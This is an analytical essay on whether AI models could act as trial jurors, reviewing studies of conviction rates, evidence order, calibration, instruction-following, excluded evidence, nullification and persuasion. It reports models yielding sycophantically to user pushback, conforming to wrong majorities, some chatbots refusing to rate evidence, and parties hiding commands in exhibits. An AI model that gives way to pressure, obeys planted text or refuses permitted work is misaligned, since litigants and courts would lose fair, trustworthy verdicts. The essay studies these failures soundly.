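NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* presents this caution as a strength, which is partly right. The model never convicted when the examiner's finding was inconclusive, while 21 per cent of the human jurors did. In the other study from Pekka Santtila's team, on sexual assault, models also convicted less often than people, even though their guilt ratings were similar or higher. The ratings in the forensic study were close too. After a simple identification, GPT-4o's average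 estimate of the chance that the defendant fired the gun was 62 per cent and the human jurors' was 69 per cent, both far below 0.909.

GPT-4o's average conviction rate of 9.4 per cent was much lower than its rate when nobody challenged the expert. The published counts imply that at least 520 of the 525 convictions came from the 1,400 runs with neither cross-examination nor the report, a conviction rate of about 37 per cent. With the wording recommended by the US Department of Justice, the rate in those runs was 76 per cent. When the examiner said only that the bullet "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun, GPT-4o still convicted in 38 per cent of them. That looks like a failure to apply the criminal standard, since the case contained little other evidence against the defendant. The human jurors did worse, at 60 per cent, but a model that depends this heavily on a good cross-examination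 would be dangerous for a defendant with a bad lawyer.

The drop in convictions also does not show that the model gave the scientific criticism the right weight, because a model that acquits whenever it reads anything critical would have produced the same results. Acquittal is a reasonable verdict in this case. With an error rate of 1 in 46, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most about 46, which would raise starting odds of 1 to 9 to a probability of 0.84. Another version of the experiment could pair the report with a case in which fingerprints and a confession also point to the defendant. A careful juror should then convict despite the weakness of the firearm evidence.

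A low conviction rate is not evidence that a juror is accurate. In a group of 100 defendants, 60 of whom are guilty, a juror who acquits everyone never convicts an innocent person but frees all 60 guilty ones. Another juror convicts 55 of the guilty and 2 of the innocent. If a wrongful conviction counts as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the first juror's errors add up to 60 and the second's to 25. To tell the two jurors apart, a tester needs cases in which the defendant is clearly guilty as well as cases in which he is not.

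### The order of the evidence

In the burglary example, the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects models' ratings of guilt. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and varied which passage came first. In half the runs, the model also had to rate the defendant's guilt after the first passage. The final ratings below run from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The human participants, from an earlier study, were Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople.

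| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| Humans, earlier rating too | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o, earlier rating too | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2, earlier rating too | 4.75 | 5.35 |

Humans, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence they saw last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, so it may shrink further in newer models. Asking for a guilt rating before the final one made the order matter more for all three. It also raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings in both orders, possibly because the model anchored on its first answer. A court could therefore change the verdict by asking an AI juror to rate guilt after each witness.

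Instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling the model to take its time reduced it by about a third of a point in GPT-4o but made no clear difference in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer made the order effect larger. A more practical remedy is to run the case in both orders and reject a verdict that changes. This is easy with two short passages but harder with a real transcript, because a cross-examination makes no sense before the testimony it challenges.

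### Conflicting evidence and confidence

A model can identify evidence against its conclusion and still give it too little weight. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this in fact-checking, not in trials. Models received a claim and evidence about it, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but raised a concern about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models labelled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

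In one version of the experiment, newer models listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled one way on 27 of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and in 18 of those 27 rulings it had listed evidence pointing the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 ruled one way on 33 of the 150 claims, and had listed opposing evidence in 23 of those rulings.

A juror can reasonably rule against evidence they have listed, for example when they hear an alibi and disbelieve it. The "conflicting" labels also came from annotators whose judgments Xu did not independently confirm, and Xu turned off or minimized the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped. Still, Xu described the "conflicting" answer in detail in the prompt and told the models not to force such cases into a direction. In a separate test without the evidence lists, Xu replaced these instructions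 with a neutral list of the four answers, and the four models tested ruled one way or the other on about 60 per cent of the conflicting claims. An AI juror would make the equivalent error if it listed a serious reason for doubt and convicted without having an answer to it.

The models' confidence was little help in spotting their errors. Confidence is useful to a court only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the claims a model holds with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be true. A common measure of calibration groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For the panel of older models, the average gap was 7 percentage points on claims with clear evidence, which is fairly good. But when the panel wrongly ruled one way on claims with conflicting evidence, which contested trials more closely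 resemble, its mean confidence was 0.90, almost as high as the 0.93 for its correct rulings on clear claims.

Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 70 per cent of defendants are guilty, a model that gives every defendant a 70 per cent probability of guilt is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one defendant from another. A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident near the threshold, where errors change verdicts. Suppose it gives a 95 per cent probability of guilt in cases where only 87 per cent of the defendants are guilty. A tester would need about 80 such cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the problem. The correct answers would have to be known, so the cases would have to be staged events or invented cases with facts fixed in advance.

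### When the evidence runs out

When the evidence does not settle what happened, a court must still decide, and it does so by applying the burden of proof. A fact-finder can apply it only after recognizing that the evidence is insufficient, and Linna and Linna doubt that language models recognize this well. Xu's results give some support to this doubt. On 35 claims that one dataset labels as having insufficient evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled one way or the other on 9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 on 20 per cent. On 50 such claims in a second dataset, the figures were 38 and 42 per cent.

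A simple test of the burden of proof uses two drivers who collide at a crossroads. Each says their own light was green, both are equally believable, and there is no other evidence. The claim should fail whether the first driver sues the second or the second sues the first. A model that finds for the first driver in both cases is accepting that driver's account instead of applying the burden, and a model that always finds for the plaintiff is applying it backwards. The tester should then add a traffic camera recording that clearly supports one driver, who should now win whoever brings the case. A model that rejects every claim would fail this test when the supported driver sues.

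Missing evidence can matter even when the remaining evidence points one way. The evidence scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should expect reasonably complete evidence before it finds against anyone. If a plaintiff sues a bus company solely because it owns 80 per cent of the buses in town, a sensible fact-finder will ask why nobody has produced the route schedules. An AI juror should notice the gap too, without assuming the schedules would have favored either side. In a criminal trial, it also must not hold the defendant's silence against him.

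### Believing witnesses

Much of the evidence in a trial comes from people who may be lying or mistaken. A transcript preserves their words, including contradictions and changes of story, but loses their tone, hesitations and gestures, and with them it can lose part of the meaning. "He was standing about there" doesn't tell a reader where the witness pointed, and "Oh, sure, he was a perfect gentleman" could be praise or sarcasm. Linna and Linna conclude that judging credibility involves cues well beyond the written record.

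But human jurors are not very good at detecting lies from those cues. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 participants, who were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. Participants recognized 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies, so an impression of lying has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Suppose the man accused of burglary testifies that he was at home, and only a guilty man would say so falsely. In the version where the neighbors had talked, a juror's feeling that he was lying should raise the probability of guilt from 0.87 to 0.89, which is still too low to convict.

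Most of those experiments used short statements by strangers with little at stake, while jurors may watch a witness for hours under cross-examination, so the figure of 1.2 might be too low for a trial. Even so, being unable to observe demeanor is probably a smaller handicap for an AI juror than it first appears, and it could be an advantage if nervous but honest witnesses make a bad impression on people.

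Video would let the model see a witness point and hear a sarcastic tone, which a transcript leaves out, but it could also lead the model to treat nervousness as evidence of lying. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them, so sound may be more useful than pictures. A tester could stage an event, ask some of the witnesses to lie about it, film all the testimony, and give it to the model as a transcript, as audio and as video. Testing human jurors on the same recordings would show whether they do any better.

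## Following the judge's instructions

Besides weighing evidence, jurors have to apply the law as the judge states it, ignore any evidence the judge excludes, and refuse an improper direction, such as an order to convict. A model trained simply to obey would do the first two well, but it would also follow the improper direction.

### Applying the law as stated

Some of the most careful experiments on whether models follow the law gave them judges' work, not jurors'. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, a commander had supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether this made him guilty even if he had not specifically directed his support towards the attacks. Some of the 31 federal judges read an earlier ruling that supported upholding his conviction, and the others read one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a man who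 regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or one who mocked the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each combination 25 times. The published figures imply that the conviction survived this often:

| | GPT-4o | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic defendant, ruling supports upholding | 100% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, ruling supports upholding | 96% | 100% |
| Sympathetic defendant, ruling supports reversing | 80% | 83% |
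| Unsympathetic defendant, ruling supports reversing | 72% | 88% |

Each of the judges' percentages comes from ten judges or fewer, but the difference in the first row is large. Most judges reversed the sympathetic defendant's conviction even though the earlier ruling was against him, while GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran call the model's approach formalism, which means applying the stated rule without weighing sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

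In one experiment, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98 per cent of the time when an earlier ruling supported upholding it, and 76 per cent of the time when the ruling supported reversal. Law students moved further, from 92 to 60 per cent. GPT-4o was free to depart from the ruling, which was not binding, but a juror who reacted this weakly when the law changed in the defendant's favor would be dangerous.

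Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still made no significant difference, but the effect of the earlier ruling disappeared. An instruction can therefore change a model's decisions without having the intended effect, so a court would have to test the wording of its jury instructions on the model it planned to use.

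The newer experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. It gave GPT-5 a dispute that 61 federal judges had decided in a study by Klerman and Spamann. A woman was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial harm at $750,000. Kansas law, as described in the materials, limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judge had to choose which state's law applied. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. Posner and Saran, like the original study, took that to be the state where both people lived.

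GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52 per cent of their decisions. Neither favored the more sympathetic party. The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages, since they applied it in 31 per cent of decisions although the law required it in 46 per cent.

The gap of 48 percentage points probably exaggerates the judges' failings. South Dakota's test lists several connections a court should consider, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the shared home state is the only correct answer. Wyoming's rule is much clearer. Based on the published figures, judges followed the law an average of about 77 per cent of the time in the four versions set there, compared with about 45 per cent in South Dakota. The judges also had only 50 minutes.

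An older model's failure is more instructive than GPT-5's perfect score. GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50 per cent of runs because it chose the law of the shared home state every time, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming. It applied the same legal doctrine regardless of which one the materials specified. An AI juror with this fault could look reliable in one state and misapply the law in every case in another.

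GPT-5 did not make this mistake, but the experiment was a weak test of whether it would set aside its own knowledge of the law. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit on damages in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had written their materials. GPT-5 applied the limit as the materials stated it, which is what a juror should do with a judge's instruction. But it could not complete a passage from the 2019 ruling, so it may not have known that the law had changed.

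*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that models can also follow instructions too rigidly. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced legal rules against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

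Jurors are often right to follow instructions rigidly, but some laws require them to weigh the circumstances. A jury deciding whether a driver was negligent has to ask what a reasonable person would have done on that road in that weather. A model that stopped considering the circumstances because it was told to follow the law would be misapplying the law.

All of these experiments test legal rulings, not fact-finding. In the two cases that Posner and Saran used, the facts were settled and the law was in dispute, while a jury normally decides disputed facts under settled law. A model could choose the right state's law every time and still believe a lying witness. Models may not be consistent on legal questions in general, either. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) finds that their interpretations of legal language are unstable and differ from people's.

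A test closer to a juror's work would keep the evidence the same and change the instruction. Suppose a man punches an attacker when he could safely have walked away. American states differ on whether he had a duty to retreat, which can decide whether he acted in lawful self-defense. The model should convict if the instruction includes that duty and acquit if it doesn't. The tester should also include an invented rule, to check that the model follows the instruction rather than recalling a particular state's law.

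### Ignoring excluded evidence

Jurors sometimes hear evidence before the judge rules it out. A witness may reveal that the defendant confessed during an illegally recorded phone call, and the judge then tells the jury to disregard the confession. Many American judges have doubted that this works. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers knew the idea to be "unmitigated fiction". Sklansky argues in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* that these instructions probably do work, but imperfectly.

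The research on mock jurors fits that view. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably affects verdicts and that telling jurors to ignore it does not effectively eliminate the effect. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, give an idea of how much can remain. Their American participants listened to an ambiguous case about $5,200 stolen from an employer's safe. Some also heard about an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. The published odds imply these conviction rates:

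| What the mock jurors heard | Convictions |
| --- | --- |
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, instruction explaining that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, instruction admitting that disregarding it is hard and asking for an effort | 75% |

The wiretap raised the conviction rate by 38 percentage points, and the plain instruction removed only 12 of them. Dividing 12 by 38 gives a simple obedience score of about 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that jurors decided as if they had never heard the evidence. A score above 1 would mean that they had overcorrected, convicting less often than jurors who had not heard it.

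The same score would work for an AI juror, as long as the excluded evidence affects its verdicts in the first place. Engel and colleagues expected prior convictions to bias their participants too, but found no significant effect in any of five versions. If an AI juror convicts equally often with and without a prior conviction in the record, researchers can't measure whether it obeys an instruction to ignore the conviction.

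Better instructions can help people set aside evidence they have heard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) combined four methods, including giving jurors a reason to disregard the evidence and asking them to commit to doing so. Mock jurors given all four convicted less often than those given only the standard instruction. The target is the conviction rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, because jurors who convict less often than that may be discounting lawful evidence as well.

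The available evidence on models comes from grading tasks, which are very different from trials. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt included a low score that was chosen at random but presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw this score.

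The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score when grading one of the texts. The earlier score lowered the model's grade by 0.43 points without this instruction and by 0.46 points with it, so the instruction did not help. Asking the model to analyze the text step by step increased the effect to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. Seeing a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74 per cent whether or not it saw the wrong label, but some individual answers still changed. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had sorted correctly without seeing that label, and improved on enough others to make up for them. A changed verdict matters to the defendant even if average accuracy stays the same, so a tester should also count changes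 in individual cases.

A warning worked better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), though this task was not a trial either. Models had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors when it had only the documents, but only 1 of 24 when it also received an incomplete record that listed the old standards as still in force. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models tested caught most of the errors it had caused them to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms.

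Neither study is a good guide to how a current model would treat an excluded confession. A confession is often true, so a model that aims at accurate verdicts has a reason to use it, whereas a random score contains no useful information. Some human jurors seem to ignore the judge for the same reason. A more capable model might be better at keeping the confession out of its reasoning, or better at finding other reasons for the verdict the confession suggested.

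### Running the case again without the evidence

Jurors can't unhear a confession. If an instruction to disregard it is not enough, the judge has to declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors. With an AI juror, the court could delete the confession from the record and run the case again in a new session. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise describe leaving out irrelevant information as the direct safeguard.

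The deletion would have to include the lawyer's objection, the judge's instruction and every later mention of the confession, because an order to ignore a confession reveals that there was one. Both sides should check the edited record before the model gets it.

Rerunning a case could also help on appeal. American appeal courts often have to decide whether wrongly admitted evidence affected a verdict, and with a human jury they can only make an informed guess. With an AI juror, a court could run the case several hundred times with the evidence and several hundred times without it, then compare the conviction rates.

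Deleting evidence does not work when the judge admits it for one purpose only. Suppose the man accused of burglary testifies that he was at home, and the prosecution shows that he has a conviction for fraud. In a US federal trial, the judge gives a limiting instruction explaining that the jury may use the conviction to decide whether he is telling the truth, but not to infer that he is the sort of person who commits burglary. Deleting the conviction would remove a legitimate reason to doubt his alibi, but if it is kept, the model could still draw the forbidden inference.

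A tester can still check which inference the model draws by comparing two versions of the case. In the first, the defense depends on the man's word. In the second, he testifies only about something both sides accept, such as the date he moved to the neighborhood. His honesty doesn't matter there, so the fraud conviction should not affect the verdict. If it does, the model is probably treating it as evidence of bad character.

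Evidence that counts against only one defendant is easier to handle. In the robbery case that Harrington and Stillwell used, George's confession might be admissible against George but not against William. The court could run the model separately for each man and leave the confession out of William's record.

Even a clean deletion has limits. If a lawyer built a cross-examination around the confession, removing it may leave questions that make no sense, and the model might guess what is missing. The model may also know about the confession from its training data. If the jury includes humans alongside the AI, or uses the AI only as an adviser, the human jurors have still heard the confession.

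### Whose instructions come first

A human juror takes directions from the judge. An AI juror would also have rules that a company trained it to follow and standing instructions written by court staff or a contractor. The judge's directions on the law should prevail over both, but chatbots usually rank instructions in almost the opposite order.

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Earlier versions ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business using the model, then those of the person typing. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI now treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, but only within firm boundaries that it sets.

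Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to set out the values it wants its Claude models to have, has a similar order. It generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (businesses that build products on the model), and then to users, but this is not a strict hierarchy. A court that set up a Claude juror would be the operator, and a judge who typed instructions into it would probably be a user.

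The judge's words might have even less authority if they reached the model only as part of the trial transcript. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information, not as commands. This is a sensible defense against a party who hides a command in an exhibit, but it means the court needs a separate, clearly marked channel for the judge. The court's standing instructions should also state that the judge's directions on the law override them.

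A court could not override the developer's rules in this way. Those rules would rarely matter in a burglary trial, but a trial about bomb-making might require the model to discuss instructions that its developer has trained it not to discuss. Some chatbots asked to act as jurors have refused to rate evidence. Before a trial began, the court would need to know about such conflicts and know that the developer would not change the rules during it.

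An American judge may not order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence is. The independence of juries owes much to a 1670 English case in which a court locked up jurors without food and later fined them for refusing to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison instead of paying the fine, and a higher court freed him.

An AI juror has to distinguish instructions about the law from instructions about the facts. A judge may tell jurors, "If he entered the building intending to steal, that is burglary", but not "You must find that he intended to steal". A tester could give the model pairs of proper and improper instructions like these, first as if from the judge and then in the court's standing instructions. An official worried about delays might, for example, write "convict if in doubt" there. The test needs both kinds of instruction,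 because a model that ignored every instruction would pass a test made up only of improper ones.

It is harder to say what the model should do if the judge gets the law wrong. Human jurors have to apply the instruction anyway, and an appeal court can correct the mistake. An AI juror might recognize the error at once. But if it silently applied its own version of the law, neither side could object, and the model might itself be wrong, as GPT-4.1 was about Wyoming. It would do better to send the judge a note, as jurors already can, let both sides respond, and then follow the judge's answer.

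### When the law itself seems unjust

A juror's conscience sometimes objects to a lawful instruction. In jury nullification, jurors acquit a defendant whose guilt has been proved because they think the law, or its use in the case, is unjust. American juries can do this because they give no reasons, courts cannot punish them for their verdicts, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal.

In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court treated jury nullification as a power and not a right. Two sailors were on trial for murdering their ship's second mate. The jurors asked whether they could convict the men of manslaughter instead, and the judge replied that nothing in the evidence would justify it. The Supreme Court approved that answer and held that federal jurors must take the law from the judge. Federal judges therefore do not tell jurors that they can nullify, and they may remove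 a juror who clearly intends to.

This compromise depends on the secrecy of the jury room, which lets jurors nullify even though nobody officially gives them that power. It offers little help to a developer, who has to decide whether to train a model to nullify.

The best case for an AI juror that never nullifies starts with the number of trials it could decide. When twelve people acquit a man who broke a drug law, the law still applies to everyone else. If courts across the country used the same model and it refused to convict because it judged that law unjust, it would in effect repeal the law, although nobody had elected the model or its developer. Nullification also has a mixed history. A general permission to follow one's conscience covers both the northern juries that refused to convict some people who had helped escaped slaves and the southern white juries that acquitted some white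 men who had murdered Black people.

A model that never nullifies is also easier to test. It should convict whenever the evidence proves guilt, so an unexpected acquittal is a sign of an error. If the model may nullify, the same acquittal could result from conscience, prejudice in the defendant's favor or a misunderstanding of the evidence.

The best argument for letting an AI juror nullify, or acquit despite proof of guilt, is that legislators write criminal laws in general terms and cannot foresee every cruel result. Suppose a man illegally buys cannabis for his dying wife and admits it. A prosecutor who expects the jury to refuse to convict may never bring the case. If AI jurors always convicted, that restraint would disappear everywhere at once, and a government that passed an oppressive law could count on every jury to enforce it. Posner and Saran raise a similar worry about judges.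 If bending the rules helps the law develop and keep public acceptance, a model that applies them rigidly could endanger the rule of law. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

The argument from reach counts against both designs, because a nullifying model could cancel a good law nationwide and an obedient one could enforce a bad law without exception. On balance, the obedient model seems safer where people can still stop an unjust conviction, for example when human jurors serve alongside it. The case for obedience is much weaker where nobody else has that power.

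As a middle course, the model could object openly. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, declining a task it finds seriously wrong rather than secretly doing it badly. An AI juror could report that the evidence proves guilt but that it will not convict. This would be more honest than a silent acquittal, but it would protect the defendant only if the court had to respect the objection. Under the present rules, a judge could replace the objecting model with a more obedient one.

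If an AI juror may follow its conscience, someone has to decide what that conscience contains. At present this would mostly be the developer, since OpenAI and Anthropic write the documents that describe their models' values. A legislature could decide instead, but it can already write exceptions into its laws and has little reason to authorize a machine to defy them. Basing the AI's conscience on average public opinion would be more democratic, but it would leave out unusual views, and a unanimous human jury protects defendants partly because one person with such a view can prevent a conviction.

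A court could try to restore the variety by giving twelve AI jurors different moral outlooks. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, every model gave its harshest verdicts when it played strongly conservative jurors, so whoever chose the mix of outlooks would considerably influence the verdicts. Posner and Saran doubt that AI systems could reproduce the variety of experience and moral commitment found among human judges. They also doubt that voters would accept decisions from a machine that they could not influence the way they can influence courts, through appointments.

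After the values are chosen, there is still the question of how often the model should act on them. The models that Katz and Zamir tested disregarded legal rules when told to decide by what was just, so a model permitted to nullify in rare cases could end up doing so often. A tester could give the model a series of cases in which the defendant admits the crime, ranging from an ordinary theft to the husband who bought cannabis, and record where it begins to acquit. Human mock jurors could judge the same cases to show how often people nullify, but somebody would still have to decide how often an AI should.

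## Responding to lawyers and to other jurors

Jurors must follow the judge's directions, but much of what they hear comes from people with no authority over them. Lawyers argue for their clients, and other jurors argue for the verdict they favor. A good juror changes their mind when someone points out that a parked van blocked the witness's view, but not because a lawyer is eloquent, flatters the jury or makes the same point five times, or because the other eleven jurors want to go home.

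### How much the lawyer matters

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far a model's decision depends on which advocate argues each side. They chose 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could reasonably take either side. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. For each decision, a set-up read the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates.

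The researchers assigned the advocates to the parties at random, so each should win half the time if the judge ignores the arguments. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won an average of 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the figure ranged from 63 to about 90 per cent.

Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two sides. In a separate test, they asked each judge for a decision without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result only. These are the results for four of the judges:

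| Judge | Stronger advocate won, most unequal pairing | Decision changed when the sides swapped order | Gave way to a one-sided argument | Gave way to it after seeing its own earlier answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

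With GPT-5.1 as the judge, a party's chance of winning would fall from 72 to 28 per cent on average if the two parties exchanged lawyers. GPT-5 nano looks the hardest to persuade, but probably because it could not tell which argument was better. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its decision more often than tossing a coin would have, and it was usually persuaded when it heard only one side. A court that chose the model least affected by the quality of the lawyers could therefore end up with the worst juror of the four.

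For the best models, some of the apparent effect of order may be ordinary randomness. Swapping the sides changed 11 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions. But without any arguments, that model gave its usual answer to a case 92 per cent of the time, and at that rate two runs could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time. Swapping the sides changed 18 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions, but it gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time without arguments, so randomness would explain at most 6 of those 18 percentage points.

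Claude seems to have yielded to pressure. It changed its decision 11 per cent of the time when it read the opposing argument on its own, and 55 per cent of the time when it read the same argument as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A court could avoid much of the problem by giving the model both sides' arguments together and never letting one lawyer talk to it alone.

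Advocates persuaded judges partly through the legal substance of their arguments. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight match-ups, though only one margin was statistically significant. Some judges also responded to the number of points an advocate made. Qwen3 models favored the advocate who made more, and Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer. Arguments based mainly on the wording of the law did better than those based on its purpose, but this may be because advocates turn to the law's purpose when its wording is against them.

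Two law graduates who compared the arguments both rated GPT-5.1's highest, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the models did. The models may therefore have responded to features that lawyers don't care about. The graduates' ratings are an unreliable standard, though, since they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

It is not a fault for a better argument to win more often. Because these cases had no agreed answer, the study cannot show whether persuasion improved the decisions, and it did not measure how much the same arguments would have moved human judges. The questions were also legal rather than factual, and the study did not test emotional appeals like the defendants' speeches in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*

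A test for jurors could use an invented case with a known answer, argued by a skilled lawyer and a clumsy one who then swap sides. The verdict should stay the same after the swap, and also when the tester adds flattery to one side's speech or repeats its main point. The tester would then add a new and relevant argument, such as the parked van, which should change the verdict in a close case. Without that last step, a model that ignored the lawyers would pass.

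A party can also put text in the record to steer a model rather than inform it. The court has to screen both sides' documents equally, because screening only the defense's would leave the prosecution free to manipulate the verdict.

### Three chatbots in a mock trial

On 24 October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina. Law professor Joseph Kennedy based the trial on a juvenile case in which he had represented the defendant, and he acted as judge. According to UNC School of Law, the fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where 10 per cent of the students were Black. A white 15-year-old, Victor Fehler, testified that another Black student had demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare.

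The prosecution argued that Justus had helped the robber by standing where he did, even though he had not spoken or touched anyone. Fehler said he would have had a chance to run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about the robbery. The defense argued that fear can cause an honest witness to make mistakes, and that Fehler may have made racial assumptions when he saw three Black students together. The jury mainly had to decide whether Justus had shared the robber's intent.

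Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. A university librarian, Rolando Rodriguez, had their words converted to text and fed to the models as the trial went on. In *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, Cade quotes the student prosecutor as saying she still found herself watching her tone of voice and body language, as she would with a human audience.

The models deliberated for nearly 13 minutes. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first, because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude argued that presence and an ambiguous reaction under stress did not prove shared intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Grok described itself as "torn". After several rounds, ChatGPT concluded that the evidence of intent was ambiguous, Grok agreed that guilt was speculation, and all three voted to acquit. Kennedy then revealed that the judge in the real case had convicted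 quickly and that an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

This contrast does not show that the models were right and the judge wrong. Nobody has independently established what the real defendant intended, and the judge heard different witnesses in person. Because Kennedy had been the defense lawyer, his version may also have favored the defense more than the original trial did. The models decided the case only once, so another run might have ended differently. Models in other experiments have tended not to convict, so the acquittal could reflect that tendency rather than a careful assessment of this evidence.

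A more informative experiment would give the models the same transcript several hundred times, along with a second version in which Justus tells Fehler to hand over the money. If a jury acquitted in both versions, its caution in the first should not count in its favor.

### Argument or pressure

ChatGPT gave a sensible reason for changing its position, but it was also the only juror leaning towards conviction. A tester could find out whether the arguments or being outnumbered mattered more by rerunning the deliberation and showing ChatGPT the other jurors' votes without their reasons. If it switched as often as it did when it saw the reasons, the arguments probably made little difference.

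Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, using questions with one correct answer. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 6.7 per cent when they were asked to reason step by step before answering, so current models that reason by default may be less conformist.

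The models' answers also depended on who was speaking. When the researchers told a model that it and the other participants all belonged to "Group Blue", a meaningless label, it gave in 16.4 per cent of the time. When the others belonged to "Group Green", the figure fell to 4.2 per cent. The models followed a wrong majority of AI systems in 17.4 per cent of trials and a wrong majority of humans in 11.8 per cent. On a jury with both human and AI members, an AI juror might therefore give too much weight to the other AI jurors' views. Removing the speakers' names and labels would be a simple precaution.

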